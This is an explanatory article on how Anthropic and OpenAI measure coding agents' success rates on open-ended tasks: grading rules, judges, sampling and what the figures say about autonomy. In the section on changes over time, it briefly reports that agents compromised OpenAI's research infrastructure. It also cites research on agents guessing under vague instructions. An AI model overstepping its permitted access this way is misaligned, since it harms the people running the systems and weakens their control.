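# Success rates of coding agents on open-ended tasks: how they are measured and what they show about autonomy

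## What a success rate for a coding agent is

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and acts on the results over many steps. Its success rate is the share of its tasks that count as successful under a stated rule. Outside evaluators and the companies that build coding agents publish these rates, usually to show how much programming the agents can now take over.

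In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a success rate of 76% on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model read the record of each stretch of work and decided whether the agent had succeeded. To interpret such a rate, a reader needs to know what was counted and who or what judged success.

### What the agent does

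Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, checks the result and repeats. For example, a user might ask the agent to "fix the failing tests". A test is a small program that runs part of the software and reports whether it behaved as intended. The agent might run the tests to see which ones fail, read the error messages, search the project for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. If one still fails, the agent starts another round using the new error message. A long task repeats this loop many times. Nobody writes out the sequence beforehand, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

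While the agent works, the person can stop it with a keystroke or type a correction that it reads once its current action finishes. A session is one continuous stretch of this work, from the person's first request to the agent's last reply. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each message from the person led to around ten actions by the agent, sometimes over a hundred.

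Sessions are an imprecise unit to count because a person can reopen an earlier session and continue in it, or copy its history into a new one. A session can therefore contain several tasks or only part of one.

### Bounded and open-ended tasks

Anthropic explains how open-ended a task is with three requests that an employee might receive as their career advances. A beginner is asked to fix a broken export button. Someone with more experience is asked to find out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people are asked to decide what the team should build next quarter.

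The export-button task is bounded, meaning that the goal and the test of completion exist before work starts. According to Anthropic's guide to building tests, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a good test task is one on which two experts working independently would reach the same verdict about whether an attempt passed. The export-button task easily meets this criterion because clicking the button either produces a file or doesn't.

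Diagnosing the slow network is an open-ended task. The goal is clear enough, but the task has no clear specification, and the person does not know in advance what form the answer will take. The cause could be failing hardware, a wasteful program or a setting that somebody changed last month. Once the agent suspects a cause, the diagnosis can still be checked by removing it and seeing whether the slowdown goes away.

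Anthropic's example from its own open-ended tier is of this sort. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude the problem with little more than some text and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic estimated that a person would have needed two to three days.

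The question about next quarter lacks even that later check. Sensible people will disagree about the answer, and any verdict comes months later. At most, the session record would show that the person liked the proposal. Both requests are open-ended, but a grader can assess the network much more fully than the quarterly plan. A high success rate on "open-ended tasks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks of each kind it includes.

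Real requests also change during a session. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions, in which developers rarely specified a task at the outset and instead refined it as they went. Somebody who starts with the export button may, five messages later, be asking whether the export format was a good idea. Anyone who classifies finished sessions by how open-ended they were is therefore using information that wasn't available at the start.

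### The four choices behind a rate

A coding agent's success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts counted. It depends on which attempts evaluators count, how they sort those attempts by difficulty, what rule defines success, and who applies that rule.

The way unclear outcomes are counted can change a success rate substantially. Suppose that out of 100 sessions, 60 succeed, 20 fail and 20 have unclear outcomes. The rate is 60% if the unclear sessions are included and 75% if they are excluded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers coding agents used by the company's own researchers, excludes them. Those sessions are probably not a random sample, since outcomes are hardest to establish in open-ended work.

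Some attempts never reach the data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to have their work logged. A model scored the success of each session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. The paper calculates that counting abandoned sessions missing from the logs as zeros would lower the average to 65.9 if they made up 10% of all sessions, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%.

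On test tasks, the evaluator can also run the same task several times, and the success rate then depends on how the attempts are combined. If an agent succeeds on 75% of independent attempts and gets three tries, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The first figure matters more to someone who needs the agent to work every time.

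Anthropic sorts sessions by difficulty into four classes, from trivial to open-ended, whereas OpenAI sorts by the time a person would need. The two orderings can disagree. Renaming something by hand in two thousand files takes a person a long time but isn't open-ended, while a vague question may take only ten minutes. Moving the boundary between classes can also raise success rates even if no agent has improved. Suppose agents succeed on 90% of "substantial" sessions and 50% of "open-ended" ones. If the sorter moves a batch with a 70% success rate from the first class to the second, both averages go up.

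The two companies also define success differently. For its 76%, Anthropic required that the agent clearly succeed without needing corrections. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention, meaning that a person corrected, redirected or took over from the agent. If an engineer steps in once and the agent then finishes the job, the session can count as a success at OpenAI but would probably fail under Anthropic's rule. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic also reported a stricter measure, verified success, which requires hard evidence in the record, such as passing tests or committed code (code saved into the project's history).

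Finally, a grader has to apply the rule. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds in its guide. Automatic checks are cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a correct solution that takes an unexpected form. Human experts set the standard for the other graders, but they are slow and expensive. A model judge is a language model that reads the record and decides whether the agent succeeded. It can grade free-form work, but it can give different verdicts on the same record, so it needs calibrating against human graders. With thousands of open-ended sessions, there is often no test to run and nobody has time to read the transcripts, so a model judge is the only option left.

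### Fixed tasks and real work

Evaluators measure success rates in two settings. In the first, they give every agent the same fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, so they can compare two agents, or the same agent before and after a change. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of real problem reports from Python projects. A solution passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

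Tasks that can be scored automatically tend to be less like ordinary work. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmark scores can be too high or too low as measures of ability. A task specified precisely enough to score automatically can also be trained for, so scores can overstate ability on other work. Conversely, an agent that could do the task may fail because it hits a website's request limit or a CAPTCHA.

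The scoring can also be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound result. An agent should be able to solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question (task validity), and a pass should mean that the agent really solved it (outcome validity). One of its examples is τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that includes deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable airline ticket. An agent that returned nothing passed those and scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time.

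The second setting is real work, where the rate comes from sessions that people would have held anyway. These sessions include vague requests and half-documented code. But the tasks do not repeat, and people may well bring harder problems to a better model, so a change in the rate can reflect different tasks as well as a different agent. There is also no answer key, and the result depends partly on the person's own skill.

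One could fairly describe the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected as mostly successful or as full of friction. The model judge gave 87.5% of them a score of 50 or more. But users corrected the agent, reported failures or interrupted it in about half of all turns, and only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in users' commits.

Some evaluators give an agent one demanding real-world task and read the logs closely. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable manual intervention, after it forgot where certain credentials were stored. A single run can show that a task is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. The researchers warn that headline results can overstate an agent's autonomy unless evaluators carefully document interventions.

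### Three meanings of autonomy

People read success rates as evidence of autonomy because an agent that completes an afternoon's programming without being corrected seems not to have needed anyone. The same inference appears in public summaries. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a release about an international review of AI, lists "autonomous operation" among the capabilities that have improved, alongside the finding that systems can now complete some software tasks that would take a programmer several hours.

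Researchers measure autonomy in different ways. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field's definitions, some grade it by the agent's performance on tasks, others by the agent's role or the user's. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines a highly autonomous agent as one that chooses both its goal and its method, with almost no human involvement. This definition combines finishing without help, choosing the method and choosing the goal, but an agent can do some of these without the others.

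Finishing without help is the closest of the three to a success rate, at least when the rule forbids corrections, but ability and autonomy still differ. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as the developer's decision. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before each action, while a program that can only do arithmetic may run all day unsupervised. A long task also doesn't imply a long unsupervised run. The time horizon, a widely quoted measure of the length of task an agent can finish, is based on how long the task takes a human, as the evaluation group METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

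An agent can also finish without help because it guessed. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks in running software infrastructure and varied how clear the instructions were, while keeping the environment and the safe action the same. Vaguer instructions mainly made the agents guess rather than fail. A success rate may not distinguish a lucky guess from a well-founded decision, but only the well-founded decision is a good reason to leave the agent alone.

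The engineer with the slow network leaves the choice of method to the agent. Anthropic writes that, in engineering, humans supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. However, in a study of 400,000 sessions from its users at large, the company found that people made about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change, but about 70% of the planning decisions. Planning included which approach to take, so these users were still choosing a good part of the method.

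Choosing the goal means deciding that the network is worth a week of someone's time, or what to build next quarter. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain between Claude and skilled people at this, and OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities. A success rate can hardly measure how well an agent chooses goals, because someone has to state a goal before a grader can judge whether the agent reached it. When Anthropic analysed success in its 400,000 sessions, it left out the 7.7% that had no clear goal.

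## Success rates taken from researchers' and engineers' real sessions

Anthropic and OpenAI both calculate success rates from their own staff's everyday use of coding agents. Each company collects session records, sorts them by difficulty, judges the outcomes, deals with the unclear ones and averages the rest over time. Nearly every step differs between the two companies, and OpenAI changed its method between its first and second reports. Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's most quoted figure, 46%, therefore measure different things.

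Anthropic published its series in June 2026, with figures up to May. OpenAI published *The view inside OpenAI* in September, covering January to July. Its second report, *The jagged frontier*, came out in November and compares March with October.

### Collecting the sessions

Anthropic counts its staff's sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. It does not state how many sessions or people the series includes, or how the sessions divide between engineers and researchers. OpenAI counts tasks from its research organisation. It calls everyone there a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Because the tools change so quickly, its usage data cover most but not all of the organisation's work with coding agents.

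These workplaces are unusual. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview, one of the models in the series, before its release, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the same agents would work on a bank's thirty-year-old software.

Both series also leave out tasks that people didn't delegate. Researchers may never give an agent the tasks they expect it to fail, so those tasks can't count as failures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a later estimate of the share of the company's entire AI research and development that AI performs. According to the summary in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most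 of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision.

Claude's 76% success rate on the most open-ended tasks in May is not directly comparable to the 26% of work it led in August, because the two measures use different standards and different denominators. The 76% is a share of the open-ended sessions that people chose to start with Claude, while the 26% is a share of all research and development, with each task weighted by how long it would take a person.

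What OpenAI counts as one attempt is less certain. In September the company charted success on tasks but set its minimum sample in sessions. This will usually make little difference, since many sessions contain one task. However, researchers there often run several agents at once. In October, according to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of them had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at the same time. If a researcher gives the same bug to two agents and only one fixes it, counting by session gives one success and one failure, while counting by task gives one success.

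### Sorting by openness or by human time

Anthropic sorts its sessions into four tiers: trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. It defines only the open-ended tier, as vaguely specified problems whose answer the engineer can't picture in advance. OpenAI instead uses the estimated time a person would need as a proxy for difficulty.

The names of Anthropic's first three tiers suggest a scale of size, but the fourth, "open-ended", describes a different property. A large but well-specified job, such as moving a service from one database to another, would presumably be classed as "substantial". Finding out why a test fails one time in fifty would be open-ended whether it took ten minutes or a whole afternoon. The top tier therefore doesn't necessarily contain the longest work. A higher success rate there is evidence that Claude handles vague problems better, but it doesn't establish that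 Claude can finish longer tasks than before.

Human working time puts different tasks on a single scale with a familiar unit, so a reader can compare OpenAI's tiers with METR's time horizon, which also uses it. But the time is an estimate for a job that, in most cases, no person did by hand, and it depends on who one imagines doing the job. The engineer who built a system might need an hour for a change that would take a newcomer a day.

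The time needed for diagnostic work also depends on luck, which makes it hard to estimate. With Anthropic's crashing training jobs, an engineer who happened to suspect the debugging flag could have finished in a morning, while one who started with the network hardware might have spent a week. Anthropic's estimate of two to three days is reasonable, but the real range is wide, as it likely is for most problems whose answer nobody knows in advance.

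The two companies would also classify this session differently. Anthropic uses it as an example of the open-ended tier. At OpenAI, it would be too long for either of the tiers compared between March and October, because two to three working days is 16 to 24 hours and the longer tier ends at eight hours.

Whoever sorts the sessions by difficulty may also be influenced by how they went. A session with forty messages and three abandoned approaches looks harder than one in which the agent found the answer immediately, even if the requests were identical. A sorter who reads the whole record might then put the first session in a high tier and the second in a low one. If so, some of a better agent's successes would be sorted out of the top tier because they looked easy, and the success rate in that tier would understate the improvement. Anthropic does not explain who or what assigned its tiers,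 or whether the sorter knew the outcome. OpenAI was no more specific about its time estimates in September.

### Judging the outcome

Anthropic's Claude judge passes a session only if the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. The debugging session, as Anthropic describes it, would pass easily, because Claude confirmed its fix and Anthropic mentions no corrections by the engineer.

Many sessions are less clear because people refine their requests as they work, and the judge has to distinguish a correction from a new request. "Look at the other log file" could mean that the agent chose the wrong file, or that the engineer had just remembered a second one. The rule also refers to the user's tasks in the plural, and Anthropic doesn't explain what the judge does when an agent completes two tasks out of three.

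Anthropic doesn't report how often people who read the same records would disagree with the judge, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the 76% would change if engineers graded the sessions themselves. In the same article, Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a researcher had. It gave more detail about that test, reporting the number of cases and a check for bias in the judge.

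OpenAI uses what it calls an agentic classifier, which usually means a model that can look for evidence itself, for instance by opening files or checking whether a job ran, as well as reading the transcript. In September, OpenAI reported success only for tasks where it could find a ground-truth outcome, a fact that settles whether the agent succeeded. A fix for a crashed training job has one, because the job then either runs or crashes again. OpenAI's method would exclude a proposal for what to build next quarter, which has no such outcome, while Anthropic's judge could still count it as a success if the session ended well.

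In September, OpenAI also counted a task as successful if a person had stepped in, which happened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. For the November comparison, it counted only tasks that agents completed without intervention. Because the two reports define success differently, their results don't form a single series.

If S is the share of tasks that succeed with or without help, and h is the share of those successes in which somebody intervened, the unaided success rate is S × (1 − h). In the four-to-eight-hour tier, h was above one half, so the unaided rate was less than half of S. A company could truthfully report 60% success in such a tier even though its agents completed less than 30% of the tasks without help.

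Anthropic's rule is closer to OpenAI's November measure than to its September one, because the rule and the November measure both require the agent to succeed unaided. They may still differ slightly. If an agent stops to ask which of two servers it may restart and the engineer answers, the agent has not needed a correction, but it may have needed an intervention, depending on how that term is defined. OpenAI did not define it in September.

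Under either rule, corrections can also become rarer because people pay less attention. Someone running four agents reads less of what each one does. Anthropic reports that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year, and it offers the success series as evidence of the same improvement. Some of that fall could be because engineers trust the agent more and check it less. A judge that reads the full record may catch errors the engineer missed, and a ground-truth outcome, such as a working training job, is a more reliable check.

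Even a careful judge cannot see faults that appear after the session ends. Anthropic found that an automated review by Claude, run before the code went into use, would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so a session that ends with apparently working code can still have failed. The success rates also don't measure whether another engineer could understand the code and build on it. Anthropic treats this as a separate part of good code and assesses it mainly from staff opinion.

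### Unclear outcomes and small samples

Sometimes a session doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. For example, an engineer may read a plausible diagnosis and close the window without commenting on it. OpenAI left such uncertain outcomes out of its September charts, along with tasks that had no ground truth. Anthropic's rule requires a clear success, so an uncertain session presumably doesn't count as one. But Anthropic doesn't state whether it still includes these sessions in the total, and that choice alone can change the success rate considerably.

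OpenAI also removed any point on its September chart that rested on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 people. The minimum number of people prevents a few heavy users from supplying a whole month's figure, but they can still have a large influence on it if every session counts once, because usage is very uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher's daily use of agents in October was worth $2,400 at list prices, compared with $23,000 at the 90th percentile. These figures measure spending, which is not the same as the number of sessions.

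Requiring a minimum number of sessions limits random error, but only loosely. For a success rate p measured on n independent sessions, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.46 and n = 50, the margin is 14 percentage points, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 60%. With 5,000 sessions, the margin would be 1.4 points. The true margin is somewhat wider because sessions by the same person tend to be similar.

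Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate the margin of error around its 76% success rate. This omission casts little doubt on the rise, because even with only 50 sessions at the start and 50 at the end, a gain of 50 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 17 points.

### Changes over time

Anthropic reports a 76% success rate on open-ended tasks, up 50 points in six months, which implies a rate of about 26% in November 2025. It also charts the three easier tiers but states no figures for them, which makes the rise hard to put in context. A tier that started at 85%, for example, could have gained at most 15 points, however much the agent improved.

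The chart covers five models, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7. The problems people brought to them may have changed too. Anthropic cautions that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations, but the warning should also cover the overall trend, which a steady shift in the work over six months would affect as well.

Some evidence suggests that the work did change. Anthropic's staff used Claude for projects that would not otherwise have happened, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of error. Most of those fixes were probably too routine to count in the open-ended tier, but new exploratory projects could well have counted.

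OpenAI's unaided success rates also rose. EconoTimes reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, so agents did better on these tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March. The gains were almost equal in percentage points, but the longer tasks improved more in relative terms. If each rate were based on only 50 sessions, the 22-point gain on the longer tasks would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The samples are probably much larger, given how heavily OpenAI's researchers use agents.

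OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the figures don't isolate a change in ability. This caveat is stronger than Anthropic's because it applies to the whole rise. The Rundown AI notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed.

OpenAI's own data support this warning. In September OpenAI sorted its agents' output by kind of work, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. In January the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August every kind of work had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, the units of text that a model produces, so they are only a rough guide to the number of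 tasks.

An incident in July also disrupted the work. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training on July 20, and teams had to adapt their workflows to a more restricted environment. EconoTimes adds that contributions to safety and alignment research, measured in workweeks, grew by 77% between January and September. Researchers' work therefore partly changed between March and October.

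Such changes matter because success rates vary widely between kinds of work. OpenAI estimated that, between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. That 54-point gap is more than twice the rise in either time tier from March to October.

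A shift between these two kinds of work could raise a tier's average success rate even if the agents got no better at either. For example, if a tier contained only monitoring and inference code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the average would rise from about 30% to 47%. The mix within OpenAI's tiers is more varied, and better agents probably account for part of the actual rise.

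The 79% is hard to interpret because a training run may be healthy much of the time, and an agent that reports no problem will be correct at those times. Judging how well agents monitor runs requires knowing how often something was wrong and how many of those faults the agents caught.

The 25% counts only unaided successes, so the remaining 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after somebody stepped in. OpenAI's September finding suggests that such cases are common on long tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article for the technology site TechRadar, therefore misreads the figure when it reports that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks".

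According to The Rundown AI, researchers whom OpenAI interviewed at the company still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", even though unaided success had at least doubled in both tiers. Yet the median respondent to a survey of 101 people would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Researchers evidently value agents that they still have to supervise, so an agent's unaided success rate does not fully measure its usefulness.

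### Comparing the two companies' figures

The gap between 76% and 46% doesn't establish that Anthropic's agents were far ahead of OpenAI's, as a hypothetical session shows. A researcher asks an agent why a model's test scores have dropped. The agent blames the wrong dataset, and the researcher corrects the agent, which then finds a bug in the scoring program. The fix works, and a person would have needed five hours for the whole job.

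Anthropic would probably count this as a failed open-ended session because the agent needed a correction. OpenAI's September method would count it as a four-to-eight-hour task that succeeded with one intervention, while the November measure would not count it as an unaided success. If the researcher had never rerun the test to confirm the fix, Anthropic's judge might have found no clear success, and OpenAI's September method would probably have excluded the task.

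A fair comparison would require grading the same sessions with both procedures, to separate differences between the agents from differences in the grading. Outsiders currently have little chance of doing this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic does plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access to internal data comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

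The table lists the choices that hinder a direct comparison. The method details for OpenAI come from the September report unless the entry names November.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Effect on a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work counted | Claude Code sessions held by staff, number not stated | Tasks from the research organisation, covering most but not all agent use | The people and the work differ |
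| Difficulty | Four tiers, from trivial to open-ended | Estimated human time | No tier at one company matches a tier at the other |
| Grader | A Claude judge, error rate not stated | An agentic classifier, error rate not stated | One grader may be stricter |
| Success | Clear success without requiring corrections | September: success with or without help. November: success without intervention | September's rule is more lenient than the other two |
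| Unclear outcomes | Probably not successes, but unclear whether they stay in the total | Excluded, as are tasks with no ground truth | OpenAI's rate covers work that is easier to check |
| Minimum sample | Not stated | 50 sessions and 50 people per point | The margin around Anthropic's rate is unknown |
| Latest rate | 76% on open-ended tasks (May 2026) | November report: 46% for two to four hours, 35% for four to eight (October 2026) | The months and the tiers differ |
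| Rise | 50 points in six months | November report: 23 and 22 points in seven months | The mix of tasks may have changed at both companies |

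## How the rule for success changes the figure

In June 2026, Anthropic reported both the 76% success rate and rates of between 15% and 33% for the same coding agent. The lower rates come from *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, its study of about 400,000 sessions, which used a different rule for success. The people and tasks also differed, but the study's results show that changing the rule can move a success rate by about 60 percentage points for the same sessions.

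### How Anthropic classified the sessions

The sessions took place between October 2025 and April 2026 and came from about 235,000 people, who contributed fewer than two each on average. Anthropic counted only interactive use, in which a person and Claude exchange messages. It left out sessions run through other companies' editors or software development kits, and those in which someone starts the agent with a single command and has no conversation with it. This excluded use makes up a substantial share of all activity, and much of it is automated, so the study omits many of the cases in which agents work with the least human involvement.

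The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and answered fixed questions about each one; no researcher read them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the tool the company uses for such studies. The tool tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions, groups free-text answers by similarity, and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. This protects users' privacy, but it also prevents researchers from opening a session to check a verdict they doubt.

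According to the appendix, a model will give a verdict on every conversation if the question requires one, even when the conversation provides little basis for it. In the success study, the model could answer that the person had succeeded, partially succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. None of these options fit a session whose outcome was unclear from the transcript, but the model still had to choose one.

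Anthropic calls this first verdict "judged success" and added two ratings of the evidence. One covers signs of success, such as passing tests, commits that match the work and explicit confirmation from the user. The other covers signs of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts and complaints. A session is a "verified success" if the model judged it successful and the record contains at least one hard signal of success, even if there were corrections along the way.

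The evidence is uneven. Managers had the highest verified success rate of any large occupation, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may direct the agent well, or may simply be more likely to tell it when it has done what they asked.

A commit is also limited evidence, because the code may never reach a user. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The cumulative effect of AI tools on commits reached 180% with autonomous coding agents, but the gains in finished output were much smaller.

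### Results by expertise

Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task, not in their job, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate and above |
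|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success, in sessions that hit trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success, in sessions that hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned, in sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

The 28–33% range covers everyone from intermediate upwards, not only experts. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject is enough to get most of the benefit.

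Experts may choose different tasks, so Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, similar estimated value, the same month and subject, and users from the same broad occupational group. That helps, but the expertise rating still isn't independent of the success measure, because Claude based the rating partly on what the user asked it to verify. A user who asks Claude to run the tests will look more expert and will also leave more evidence of success in the record. This problem affects the gap in partial success less, because partial success doesn't require hard evidence, and that gap is still about 15 points.

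Similar caution applies to the rows on trouble. A session "hits trouble" when the record contains strong evidence of failure, which happens less often to experts. Experts who hit trouble are probably working on harder problems, since Anthropic estimates that a troubled session at the top of the expertise scale is worth roughly twice as much as one at the bottom. Experts still recovered more often, even though they were probably stuck on harder problems than the novices were.

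Occupation mattered less than expertise. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else.

### Why these rates are so far below 76%

Part of the difference is due to the users, because the 76% comes from staff at the company that builds the agent, while the study covers members of the public, some of them novices at what they were attempting. But skill can't explain most of the gap, since even the most expert group reached verified success only about a third of the time.

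The tasks differ as well. The 76% applies to the most open-ended tier of staff sessions, while the study covers everything from quick repairs to slide presentations. About 56% of its sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code and directing other agents, 17% of operating software, 14% of planning or exploring, and 13% of analysis or prose. An explanation of how a program works can fully satisfy the user without producing a test or a commit. But the difference in tasks also explains only a little of the gap. Among people in software-related jobs, verified success was 34% in sessions that changed code, four points higher than in all their sessions.

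The contrast looks larger than it is because the two figures cover different periods. The study pools data from the seven months up to April, while the 76% is for May alone. The staff rate was about 26% the previous November, so its average over the study's period would have been well below 76%.

The rule for success probably affects the figure most. For the same novice sessions, the rate is 15% if success must be complete and verified, and 77% if partial success is enough. For more expert users, it rises from around 30% to over 90%. The 76% falls between these extremes. Its rule is stricter than verified success in excluding sessions that needed corrections, but looser in not requiring hard evidence. Anthropic hasn't published results for either set of sessions under the other set's rule, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the gap comes from the rule and how much from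 the people and their work.

### The same 100 sessions under four rules

An invented example can hold the people and the work constant. Suppose a company has records of 100 sessions:

- In 40, the agent succeeds without help, and there is evidence of this.
- In 15, it appears to succeed without help, but nothing in the record confirms it.
- In 20, it succeeds after a correction, and there is evidence of this.
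- In 15, it fails.
- In 10, the outcome is unknown.

| Rule | Successes | Sessions counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, as it appears | 40 + 15 | 100 | 55% |
| Unaided success with evidence | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Success with evidence, help allowed | 40 + 20 | 100 | 60% |
| Success with evidence, help allowed, uncertain sessions dropped | 40 + 20 | 75 | 80% |

The company could publish any of these rates without misreporting a session. The 55% comes from a rule like Anthropic's for its staff, the 60% from one like verified success, and the 80% from one like the method OpenAI used in September. The 60% is comparatively high because most successes in the example leave evidence, whereas far fewer apparently did in Anthropic's study.

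Dropping the 25 uncertain sessions raises the rate from 60% to 80% because it has the same effect as assuming that 20 of them succeeded, the same proportion as in the rest. If none did, the true rate would be 60%, and if all did, it would be 85%. Readers can work out this range only if they know how many sessions the company dropped.

Excluding a share u of sessions, none of them successes, multiplies the success rate by 1/(1 − u). Excluding a quarter of sessions this way raises the rate by a third. Anthropic excluded the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal, which has a much smaller effect. Counting them as non-successes would lower a verified success rate of 33% to about 30%, assuming they were spread evenly across users.

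Two rates can also agree by accident. If the company drops the uncertain sessions and counts only unaided successes, it gets 40 out of 75, or 53%. This is almost the same as the 55% for apparent unaided success, although 15 of the successes behind the 55% have no evidence. The rates are close because requiring evidence lowers the number of successes, while dropping the uncertain sessions lowers the total.

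The rule also determines which improvements show up in the figure. Suppose a new model no longer needs correcting in the 20 sessions where its predecessor did, and nothing else changes. Apparent unaided success rises from 55% to 75%, while the two rates that allow help stay the same. Suppose instead that the only change is that the agent routinely runs tests, and these confirm the 15 unconfirmed successes. Unaided success with evidence rises from 40% to 55%, even though the agent solves no more tasks than before.

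Much of the 50-point rise on Anthropic's open-ended tasks could come from tasks that engineers previously completed by correcting Claude. Removing the need for those corrections would be real progress because it saves engineers time, but the rise doesn't show that half of these problems went from unsolved to solved.

### Whether the absence of corrections shows success

A rule based on corrections depends on users objecting to bad work and staying quiet about good work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, tested how well users' reactions predict what later happens to the code. They divided real conversations with the OpenHands coding agent into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's announcement that it had finished. They had a model label the user's next message, then compared the labels with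 later outcomes, such as whether the project accepted the change and how much of the agent's code survived in the final version.

After a correction, the success rate was only 3 percentage points lower than without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Expressions of frustration made no detectable difference. Only a request to undo the work was associated with a clearly lower success rate, a difference of 13 points.

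This is weaker evidence against the rule than it first appears. When a user points out a mistake, the agent often fixes it and the project accepts the result. The code then counts as a success in the data even though the agent needed help. The outcomes are also noisy. Agents that repeated the same failed action at least three times had a success rate 6 points higher in real use, but about 20 points lower on benchmarks. Only 4% of the segments had a record of whether the code survived, and only 6% had a record of whether the project accepted the change. The finding does show that a lack of corrections does little to predict whether the code will last, but it doesn't show that corrections are a poor measure of how much help the agent needed.

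Users may say nothing about bad work and fix it themselves later. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, people discarded about 30% of the agents' code, and they could do so without telling the agent. If they did, a judge that reads only the conversation would see no correction.

Users may also miss faults in the code. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code before and after each commit. The scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines where the agent had written virtually all the code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. Yet users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts in both kinds of session. If they were noticing and objecting to security faults, they should have pushed back more often where the agent wrote the code.

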